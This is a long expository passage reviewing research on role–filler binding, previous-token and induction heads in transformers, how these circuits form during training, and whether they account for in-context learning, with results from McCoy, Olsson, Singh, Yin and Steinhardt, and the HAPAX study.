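None of this shows how common role–filler structure is in large models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a fourth author looked for this structure directly, using a method called DISCOVER that tries to replace a network's vectors with tensor products.

1. The experimenters propose what the fillers and roles are. For a list of words, the fillers might be the words and the roles their places counted from both ends.
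2. They train a vector for each filler and each role, together with a matrix W and a constant vector b, so that $W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$ comes as close as possible to the network's own vector.
3. They put the result into the network in place of its own vector and check whether the output is still correct.

They tried it on GPT-2-XL, Pythia-12b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-14b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. In each model, they took the vector at the full stop after a list or a sentence and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from it. They then gave this decoder the tensor products in place of the model's vectors. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the decoder made no errors. For lists of three to five nouns, tensor products that used places counted from both ends as roles gave about the same accuracy as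 the models' own vectors.

For more varied sentences, the decoder reconstructed more from the tensor-product approximations than from the model's own vectors (96% versus 71% in GPT-OSS's middle layer). McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's structure is a noisy version of a tensor product, which fits their view that networks approximate symbol systems without quite implementing them.

One of the role schemes they tried on lists resembles the previous-token signal, but it makes the previous word itself the role. In "lion, trouble, kindness", "trouble" has the role "lion", whereas in an induction circuit "lion" is the filler and "previous token" is the role. This scheme did much worse than assigning roles by position in the list, although it had 301 roles instead of 12. The result concerns how a full stop summarises a whole list, so it is only weak evidence about what is represented at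 the position of "trouble".

In the more relevant tests, McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-OSS on arithmetic, syllogisms, Python code and sentence transformations, and replaced the vectors for every token of the problem at every layer. The best scheme gave each position a combination of its own token and all earlier ones, with roles suited to the task, and came within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own accuracy. Schemes that gave each position only its own token did worse. The model therefore seems to keep information about earlier tokens at later positions, as a previous-token head would.

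Next, they edited single bindings. When the text said "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they could subtract "polite" as a modifier of the object and add it as a modifier of the subject, and the model would transform "The polite economists stopped the tourists" instead. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended about 90% of the time. They could usually change which word filled a role by editing only at that word's position, but changing a word's role also required editing the traces it had left at later positions.

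They also checked whether the network binds fillers to roles systematically, by leaving some pairs out when they trained the approximation. It still worked well above chance on those pairs for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. If the network had stored each pair as a separate item, the approximation would have had no basis for predicting the missing ones. But the language model's training data may have included those pairs, so this doesn't show that the model can bind a pair it wasn't trained on.

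McCoy and colleagues analyse what the vectors contain. They do not study the previous-token head, and they leave open how attention heads produce the vectors. A good fit also does not identify the tensor product in particular. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) applied an earlier version of the method to recurrent networks and found that multiplying filler and role vectors element by element fitted about as well once the vectors were longer.

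### One role at one level

The previous-token signal is a limited binding because its role is relative to the position where it is stored. At B's position, $M e_A$ means that A came before B, while at C's position the same vector would mean that A came before C. This is less of a defect than it may seem, because fields in a computer record work the same way. Interpreting a "surname" field requires knowing whose record it is in.

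The mechanism also has only one role apart from "current token". Induction heads that match on two tokens need a second role, with a second matrix. But other heads in large models appear to represent roles such as "the item that repeats in an ABA pattern", which depend on the whole pattern and can't be determined from a neighbouring token.

More seriously, the signal cannot hold one structure inside another. Tensor products can. Smolensky (1987) presents this recursive construction as one of the method's advantages, since the filler of a role can itself be a sum of bindings. To represent ((A B) C), for example, one binds A to "left" and B to "right", and then binds that whole sum to "left" and C to "right". The cost is size. With two roles and fillers of four numbers, a pair takes 8 numbers, a pair containing pairs takes 16, and the next level takes 32. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that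 matrices would avoid this growth:

$$M_1(M_1 a + M_2 b) + M_2 c = M_1 M_1 a + M_1 M_2 b + M_2 c$$

Each position in the tree gets its own product of matrices. As the tree grows, the vector stays the same length, but the fillers interfere with one another more. The paper suggests looking for this encoding in real networks and doesn't claim to have found it.

The previous-token head can't nest bindings, even when applied repeatedly. In the toy circuit, M copies the current slot into the previous slot and ignores whatever the previous slot already holds. So M applied twice gives zero, and a second head of the same kind in a later layer would only write the immediate predecessor again. The separation of slots that makes unbinding exact also rules out nesting. To reach further back, a model needs another head with a different map, which reads the previous slot and writes to a third. The chains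 of previous-token heads that Saanum and colleagues proposed would work this way, but they would still represent a flat run of tokens.

This binding is enough to complete the A B … A pattern. A system with only bindings like this could copy, but it couldn't represent "the man who saw the dog" as the subject of a longer sentence.

### Whether the constituents are really there

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected to the tensor product itself in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990). They argued that in a Classical system, a complex symbol can't occur unless its parts occur too. For example, you can't write "John loves Mary" without writing "Mary". But in a tensor product representation, only the sum physically occurs.

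The numerical example shows why Fodor and McLaughlin thought this mattered. The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) contains neither (1, 2) nor (3, 1) as a row or a column. It can also be decomposed with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the roles and (4, 3) and (2, −1) as the fillers, and nothing in the four numbers favours one reading over the other. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents have no causal powers of their own. They argued that the activities of the units cause all of the network's behaviour, so it would be a miracle if that behaviour depended on constituents that weren't there.

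Smolensky replied that a vector's components are real in the same sense as the components of a force in physics. He accepted, most fully in a 1995 paper, that only the units' activities drive the computation step by step, but he held that the constituents still explain what the network does. If the processing is linear, its effect on a sum is the sum of its effects on the parts. The network's behaviour can therefore be derived from the constituent structure, and would be hard to make sense of without it.

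This reply is stronger for a transformer than it was in 1990. The key at B's position is $W_K e_B + W_K M e_A$, and the second term raises the attention score when the query is A. This division isn't arbitrary, because the previous-token head computes $M e_A$ as a separate vector before the model adds it to the stream. An experimenter can remove that vector alone or replace it with another token's. The edits by McCoy and colleagues suggest that bindings in GPT-OSS make the same kind of difference to its output. Fodor and McLaughlin could still answer that only the sum exists after the addition, and that the induction head reads that sum. That is true, but it is hard to see why it matters if changing one term reliably changes what the head does with the sum.

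Their other argument is harder to answer. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and Fodor and McLaughlin wanted a theory that guarantees this, rather than one that merely allows a network to be built that way. A previous-token head more or less provides this guarantee. M applies to every embedding, so a head that can record A before B can also record B before A, except for tokens whose vectors are too poor to carry the information. But nothing about transformers guarantees that training will produce such a head. McCoy and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own results, since a network might develop compositional vectors only for the combinations that appeared in training. This could explain why networks with apparently systematic representations still often fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar position.

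## How the circuit forms during training

Transformers with at least two attention layers nearly always develop a previous-token head, along with induction heads that read from it, although training could in principle produce a model without a previous-token head. To learn when these heads form, Olsson and colleagues compared copies of 34 models saved at different points in training. The models ranged from one-layer models built for the purpose to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

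### One abrupt window

For each saved copy of the model, the researchers recorded the heads' prefix-matching scores, the training loss, and how much the model gained from a longer context. They calculated this gain by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, on a geometric average.

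In models with more than one layer, the gain stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By about 5 billion it had reached roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply in the same window. The training loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The large models went through it in the first 1% or 2% of training, and one-layer models never did.

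"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" compares a model's predictions for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the window in which induction heads form. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs", so the model now predicted it again, as the ideal induction rule would.

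Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once. For the large models they had about 15 snapshots, each taken after twice as many training steps as the one before, so "at the same time" is only approximate there. They noted that models might learn to combine heads in general during this window, in which case other circuits would form alongside induction heads. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that explained the timing, and a second dataset of only books gave the same result. The change came sooner in two-layer models given the smeared keys described earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) counts this as evidence that can't be obtained by removing a head from a finished model, though how far induction heads cause in-context learning is a separate question.

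### The window moves with the training setup

Later work also finds an abrupt rise in prefix matching, but not at one fixed point. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the context length and the batch size, which is the number of sequences a model reads before each update of its weights. With B for the batch size and C for the context length, the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form was close to

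$$N = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 570{,}000$$

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the circuit is predicted to form after about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 updates. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it is predicted to form after about 820 million tokens but only 390 updates. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

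The formula works less well far from the settings that produced it. The small models of Olsson and colleagues read about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, four times the longest context in the main experiment. The formula predicts that their change would start at roughly 360 million tokens, but they went through it at 1 to 3 billion. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which in those models rose to its full value over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

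*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters each. The induction circuit reached its final size at about 6 billion tokens in models trained on The Pile and at 20 to 23 billion in models trained on DCLM. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Aoyama and colleagues, which are for when the circuit begins to grow.

The same study distinguishes the formation of induction heads from another change, in which heads come to put much of their attention on the first token of the text, as induction heads do when there is no match. In the two DCLM models, this second change was half complete only after 264 billion and 419 billion tokens, more than ten times later than the induction circuit. It was sharp in one model and gradual in the other two. "The phase transition" could therefore refer to either change, and how sharp it is depends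 on the data and the architecture.

### Why the parts improve together

A previous-token head does little for a model's predictions unless a later head uses its output, and an induction head can't find matches until a previous-token head supplies the information for its keys. Early in training, both heads therefore receive only weak gradients toward these roles.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model that learns three vectors whose product has to match a target. A version with single numbers is enough to show the effect. Let the loss be

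$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc). Each part hardly changes while the other two are small. The table shows how long learning takes, in arbitrary units of time, when some parts start at their final value of 1 and the rest start at 0.01.

| Parts still to be learned | Time to reach 0.5 | Time to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Two | 4.1 | 5.3 |
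| Three | 98 | 99.5 |

A single part improves fastest at the start and then levels off. With three parts, learning seems to stall for 98 units of time, and then most of the remaining improvement happens in about one and a half units. The parts grow throughout this plateau, but they take 50 units to go from 0.01 to 0.02, a change too small to affect the loss noticeably.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports evidence of similar slow preparation in trained models. The training samples that contributed most to the formation of induction heads were spread evenly throughout training, even though the induction scores jumped. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the window where the jump occurs, so the jump doesn't seem to need any special text to set it off.

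### Five computations in three groups

To find out which parts interact in a real network, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a task that requires copying. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture showing the same character as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so memorising the pairings didn't help.

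The model's accuracy first levelled off at 50%, when it had learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence but not which of them was correct. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. Several second-layer heads became induction heads at about this point. Accuracy was still about 98% with the strongest of these heads disabled, and also with all the others disabled instead, so the heads were redundant.

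Singh and colleagues divide the work of the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's information forward.
3. The second-layer head takes its query, key and value from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the key that represents the same item.
5. It copies the value to the output.

They then fixed some of these computations, from the first step of training, at the values a perfect circuit would produce, and let the network learn the rest. They call this method clamping. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists precisely control the activity of chosen nerve cells. They kept only the strongest second-layer head and obtained these loss curves.

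| Fixed from the start | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| First layer and matching | Smooth and exponential |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Close to exponential |

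The curves for copying alone and matching alone looked much like the curve for a single part in the toy model. Singh and colleagues concluded that the sudden drop comes mainly from three interacting subcircuits: the first layer (computations 1 and 2), the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. The last two each include part of computation 3. Fixing copying in advance shortened the plateau considerably, although earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy.

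The division also explains some delays. When the researchers used more kinds of picture, matching took longer to learn, so the sudden drop came later, but copying was unaffected. Using more labels delayed copying but not matching. In the A B … A pattern, the pictures correspond to A and the labels to B. A larger vocabulary could therefore slow both parts, since a head has to tell more tokens apart in each role.

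This explanation of sudden learning doesn't depend on what the parts compute. In the toy model with vectors, the three parts learn to reproduce a fixed block of numbers. The model has no variables, yet its loss has the same plateau and sudden drop. Any network that needs several parts at once can learn suddenly, whether it is acquiring a rule or memorising a table, so an abrupt loss curve is not evidence of a rule.

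The better evidence in these experiments comes from tests of the trained model. Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 kinds of picture that were not in its training data, and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training. It did well on both, so the matching works for new values of A, at least among handwritten characters. The evidence about B is weaker, because every label had appeared in training and only the pairings were new.

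### What the minimal model proves

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat and colleagues analyse a network simple enough to prove results about. Its input is N item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and it must output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, drawn afresh for each sequence. The network has two layers with one attention head each, and each layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding them. For vectors of length D, the network has $28D^2$ parameters, which is 114,688 for D = 64.

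They first prove that the weights can vary along only 19 dimensions during training, whatever the size of the network. The proof assumes that the weights start at zero, that every step uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating the item and label vectors together, or rotating the position vectors, leaves the data distribution unchanged. Because of the last assumption, the average weight update can't favour any direction. In the blocks of weights that compare items and labels, every update must therefore be a multiple of the identity matrix. Since these blocks start at zero, they remain multiples of the identity throughout training. The blocks that handle positions can have one other form, which shifts attention between an item and its label.

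This theorem bears on content-independence because renaming one-hot tokens is a special kind of rotation. A network with this structure can't treat one item differently from another. It has this property from the first training step, long before it can do the task, so when the loss drops, an operation that was already content-independent becomes useful. The property comes from the data, in which every item has the same statistics. Ordinary text lacks this symmetry, since "Barack" and "banana" have quite different statistics. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a language model's copying will be equally general.

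Of the 19 quantities, only three grew large in the experiments. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches, and one sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, learning was slightly faster but otherwise much the same. They did not prove that the other 16 are unnecessary but assume it in a second theorem, along with perpendicular input vectors, continuous training and a query that always refers to the last pair.

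Under those assumptions, the three quantities always become large in the same order. The output grows first, after a time proportional to the number of pairs, $N$. Even untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, and that average contains the right label, so passing it on reduces the error a little. Matching grows next, because the untrained first layer also averages, which gives each label's position a little information about its own item that the second layer can begin to use. Attention to the preceding item grows last, and quickly, because by then the rest of the circuit can use it. The total time grows as $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples it.

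### What text has to contain

A circuit that copies from the context improves predictions only if the context repeats itself. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked which features of the data make a network learn from its context instead of storing associations in its weights. They used a task with images and labels that either strategy could solve.

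Networks learned more from the context when the data were bursty, meaning that an item appeared in clusters, when there were many classes that each occurred rarely, and when the meaning of an item changed from case to case. The first two conditions hold for a word like "Grunnings", the name of a firm in the Harry Potter passage. It is too rare for a model to learn much about it in general, but once it has appeared in a text it may well appear again. Usually a network either learned from the context or relied on what it had memorized in training. It could do both when the frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as in natural language. Recurrent networks given the same kind of data did not learn from the context as transformers did.

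These experiments measured learning from context in general. Aoyama and colleagues tested what causes induction heads to form in models that predict the next token. They calculated how often each token follows each other token in web text, then generated artificial text from those statistics while controlling two quantities. Frequency is the share of positions at which a token A occurs again after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows. They trained 60 models on different combinations of the two, with a context of 64 tokens, and recorded each model's highest prefix-matching score.

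Induction heads formed only above a boundary that is roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If a repeat of A occurs at 1% of positions, B has to follow it about 89% of the time for induction heads to form. If repeats occur at 10% of positions, about 37% is enough. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. Formation seems to depend on whether copying B would usually have been right.

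Repetition alone isn't enough for induction heads to form. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text generated from made-up statistics. When each token was drawn independently of the one before it, no head scored well on prefix matching, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying. A possible reason is that training on such text doesn't reward learning that a token predicts its successor. When frequency and reliability were close to the boundary, heads formed only if the text also had a Zipfian distribution and groups of tokens with similar successors. Well above the boundary, these features made no difference.

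A longer context delays the circuit in the minimal model, but in the experiments with web text, the circuit formed after fewer updates when the context was longer and did not form at all with 16 tokens or fewer. In the minimal model, lengthening the context only adds distractors. In ordinary text, it also adds repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update. Aoyama and colleagues think these two effects dominated in their experiments. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might help because it brings repeats closer together, which works like shortening the context.

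### Copying that improves after the loss has settled

Copying can still be incomplete after the bump in the loss early in training. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. In a demanding test of copying, the model read 50 sequences of random tokens, then the first 12 tokens of one of them, and had to reproduce the 6 tokens that had followed.

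The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but accuracy on this test was still low at 10 billion and surged at about 15 billion. Olsson and colleagues' measure of the gain from a longer context had stopped growing after 1.85 billion tokens, so it would have missed the later improvement.

Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises to new cases long after it has fitted its training data. The surge came earlier with higher learning rates and with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. Stronger induction heads appeared in the shallower layers before the deeper ones. The number of weight updates mattered more than the number of tokens. Models with three different batch sizes all acquired the skill after about 38,000 updates. Aoyama and colleagues, by contrast, give a formula in which larger batches reduce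 the number of updates needed, but they found that this effect mostly disappears beyond 128 sequences per update.

The comparison with grokking is loose, since a language model never comes close to memorising its training text. The test may also exaggerate how sudden the improvement is. The model has to get all six tokens right, so if it gets each one right 70% of the time, it passes 12% of the tests. At 90% per token it passes 53%, and at 98% it passes 89%. A steady improvement in copying single tokens would therefore look sudden. The random tokens also include many rare ones, which the model probably copies better as their vectors improve. The late improvement is real either way, but it's unclear whether the model acquired something new at 15 billion tokens or got more accurate at something it already did.

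Heads that fetch information from the context can appear later still. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counted such heads in 45 training checkpoints of OLMo-2. The count was about 100 until roughly 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. The study covers a single training run and cautions that the abruptness of the rise may depend on that run's data and settings.

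### Several changes when copying is not enough

An induction head can give an answer only if it is already in the text. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used a task where the answer usually isn't there. Three tables each paired the same 64 classes of item with labels differently. The model saw four item–label pairs from one table, then a new item, and had to work out which table was in use to give the new item's label.

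A two-layer attention-only network, followed by a small classifier, learned this in three sudden steps, with a different circuit at each.

- In the first phase the model looked only at the new item and ignored the examples. Three tables offer three possible answers, and accuracy was 30% to 40%.
- In the second it also attended to the labels in the examples, without checking which items they belonged to. Accuracy rose to about 75%.
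- In the third, the first layer combined each label with the item before it, and the second layer read the combined pairs. Accuracy reached 100%.

The second circuit works by elimination. In a simplified case with two tables and no repeated items or labels, each new item has two possible labels. If one of those labels already appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the other label must be the answer. With 16 classes, this happens in 4 of every 15 contexts and raises accuracy from 50% to about 63%. Minegishi and colleagues found that the model's accuracy closely matched the accuracy calculated this way for different numbers of classes.

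In the first half of the third circuit, as in the induction circuit, a head moves each item's information one place to the right. The second half differs because the new item matches nothing in the examples and there is no label to copy. The model has to use the example pairs to identify the table, then get the answer from its weights.

With several heads per layer, as in real language models, different heads took on different circuits in parallel, and the accuracy curve was fairly smooth, with steps that were hard to see. Measurements of attention still showed the individual circuits changing abruptly. A smooth accuracy curve is therefore no better guide than a sudden one to what a model has learned. To find out when copying becomes general, researchers would have to test copies of a model saved throughout training on renamed and unfamiliar tokens.

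## In-context learning when copying is not rewarded

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions from the text it has read so far, with no change to its weights. It lets a language model pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads because they thought the heads might explain much more than copying. They proposed that induction heads, including those that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers.

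### Six arguments and their grades

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as preliminary and indirect. It gives six arguments for the hypothesis that induction heads are the mechanism behind most in-context learning, and grades how strongly each supports it in small and in large models.

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning improves abruptly in the window when induction heads form | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
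| Smeared keys, which make induction easier, bring the improvement forward | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Disabling induction heads in a trained model reduces in-context learning | Strong or medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some heads that copy random tokens also translate or match patterns | Not graded | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to improve later predictions and could extend to abstract matching | Strong for some contribution, weak for most of it | Medium for some contribution |
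| Large models look like small ones on every measurement | Not graded | Analogy |

Olsson and colleagues thought the disabling experiments were by far their best evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with multilayer perceptrons, they thought the same experiments only suggested that induction heads were the main mechanism. They had no such experiments for the largest models, where the computation required grows faster than the model does (doubling the parameters multiplies it by about 2.5).

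For large models, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning rests on correlation and analogy. Olsson and colleagues thought the most likely alternative was that, above some size, other circuits that may form during the same period of training contribute more than induction heads do. They were also more confident in their hypothesis at the abrupt change than at the end of training, since a lot can change inside a model while its score stays the same.

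### Two measures with one name

The score in these arguments is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after reading several worked examples of a task, as in the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, though they accepted that it can't isolate particular abilities.

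Two of their own observations suggest that models with the same token-loss difference can vary in how well they learn from examples. After the abrupt change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had about the same token-loss difference. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens. A two-layer model is very unlikely to match it at learning to translate from examples, so the token-loss difference must leave out much of what people usually mean by in-context learning.

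The other observation was that, for most heads that aren't induction heads, disabling the head raised the score. Suppose the loss is 4.0 at the 50th token and 3.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. If disabling a head raises these losses to 4.5 and 3.9, the difference grows to 0.6, although the model is worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the context makes up for some of the damage late in a text.

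### Heads that carry the task

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. They found these heads using a method from earlier work.

1. They average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
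3. They replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with its average from step 1 and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Function vector heads are the attention heads that most raise the probability of the correct answer, averaged over many tasks. When a model reads a shuffled prompt, adding the sum of these heads' outputs restores most of its accuracy in every model tested except Pythia 2.8B.

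Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they compared the top 2% of heads on the induction measure with the top 2% on the function vector measure. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads scored about as high on the function vector measure. An experimenter who disables the top induction heads may therefore disable some function vector heads too.

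To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of heads of one kind while sparing the top 2% of the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still reduced it a great deal. In the smallest model the two kinds mattered about equally, and the gap widened with model size.

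The result was reversed when measured by the token-loss difference. In models with at least 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling function vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* attributes much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split between the two measures in three further models. On both measures, two of these models, one grown deeper during training and one that reuses its layers, depended more on induction heads than the standard model did.

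Some of the top function vector heads that the experiment spares also do induction, and everything they contribute is counted as the work of function vector heads. So the experiment shows only that heads that do induction and little else matter little for few-shot accuracy. Matching and copying may still play a part inside the heads that matter.

This point matters because individual heads changed during training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had earlier scored as high on induction as the dedicated induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

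Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction helps a head learn something more useful, after which the head stops doing induction. This explains why the change goes only one way, but not why some function vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. If so, function vector heads with low induction scores should matter less, yet disabling them hurt performance considerably.

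Disabling heads in a finished model cannot settle either conjecture. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, that experiment shows only what the model needs at that checkpoint, and a head could have been essential to learning an ability that no longer depends on it. To test whether a head was needed for learning, researchers have to change the training.

### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

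Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did this with a method they call HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but its training ignores how well it predicts any token that an induction head could have copied. For a text $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the ignored positions are

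$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat sat", the second "cat" and the second "sat" don't count, because the pairs "The cat" and "cat sat" occurred earlier. The second "The" does count, because no earlier "The" follows a full stop.

Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on 41.7 billion tokens of The Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX. HAPAX excluded 13.2 billion of these tokens (31.7%) from the loss, which gives an idea of how repetitive ordinary text is. After training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

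A control experiment rules out that the HAPAX model had too little to learn from. Another model was trained with the same number of tokens ignored, but chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, it repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

HAPAX penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. If B followed A earlier in a text and follows it again, the loss leaves out the second B, but it includes any token that has not followed A before. A model that copies is therefore wrong at every position the loss includes. In the Harry Potter passage discussed earlier, the loss would leave out the second "Mrs Dursley" and penalise the model for predicting "Dursley" where the text has "Mrs Potter". This discourages repetition, and the model's accuracy at repeating natural text fell as training went on.

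The ordinary model's score on the token-loss difference jumped as usual, while the HAPAX model's got worse during training and ended up negative. Şahin and colleagues then recomputed the score using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the ordinary model's score did not jump suddenly, and the two models did not differ significantly. The jump that Olsson and colleagues took as the start of in-context learning therefore seems to have come mostly from copying.

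### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

Few-shot tasks can be extractive, where the answer appears in the input (such as picking the fruit from a list of words), or abstractive, where the model has to supply it (such as naming a country's capital). The HAPAX model did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of the extractive tasks where the two differed significantly. When the task was to choose the first of three words, it scored about 19%, compared with 95% for the ordinary model.

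Şahin and colleagues used 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. An abstractive task can still reward copying if it has few possible answers. For example, if every review is "positive" or "negative", the right label will usually be among the examples. So they also ran a version in which the right answer did not appear in any of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

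| Kind of task | Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as the next item in a series | 8 | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Linguistic, such as plurals | 4 | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge, such as capitals | 11 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words | 8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
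| Whole sentences, such as sentiment | 3 | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All | 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the standard version, the models differed significantly on 22 tasks, and HAPAX was better on 13 of them. When the examples did not contain the answer, HAPAX was better on 26 of 28. The two models began to improve on this version at about the same point in training.

The result of 26 out of 28 is less impressive than it looks, because keeping the answer out of the examples favours a model that has learned to avoid repetition. In the sentiment task, all five examples then carry a label other than the correct answer, so a model that copies labels will fail and one that avoids earlier answers has a good chance of getting it right. The ordinary model scored about 3% and HAPAX about 35%. The linguistic and translation tasks are a fairer comparison, because their answers seldom recur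 and the two versions of the test give nearly the same results. HAPAX did better on all eight of these tasks that showed a significant difference, although scores of 6% against 4% on translation are weak evidence about either model's ability to translate.

The accuracies are low partly because the models are small and were trained briefly. Training followed the Pythia recipe for 19,900 of its 143,000 steps, stopping only a little past the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function vector heads appear. The main comparison uses one random seed per condition, though a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar trends. The experiment is good evidence that abstractive few-shot learning can begin without the usual burst of copying, but it can't show whether a model that never learned to copy well would keep pace through a full training run.

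### The stricter version

The HAPAX model could still have learned to copy from near-repeats. In the ordinary model, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens with very similar vectors (their cosine similarity is 0.84, where 1 means the vectors point the same way). In a stricter variant, Şahin and colleagues excluded a token from the loss if it and the one before it each had a similarity above 0.3 with the tokens of an earlier pair, which removed 52.5% of tokens. Accuracy at repeating random tokens fell by 89%.

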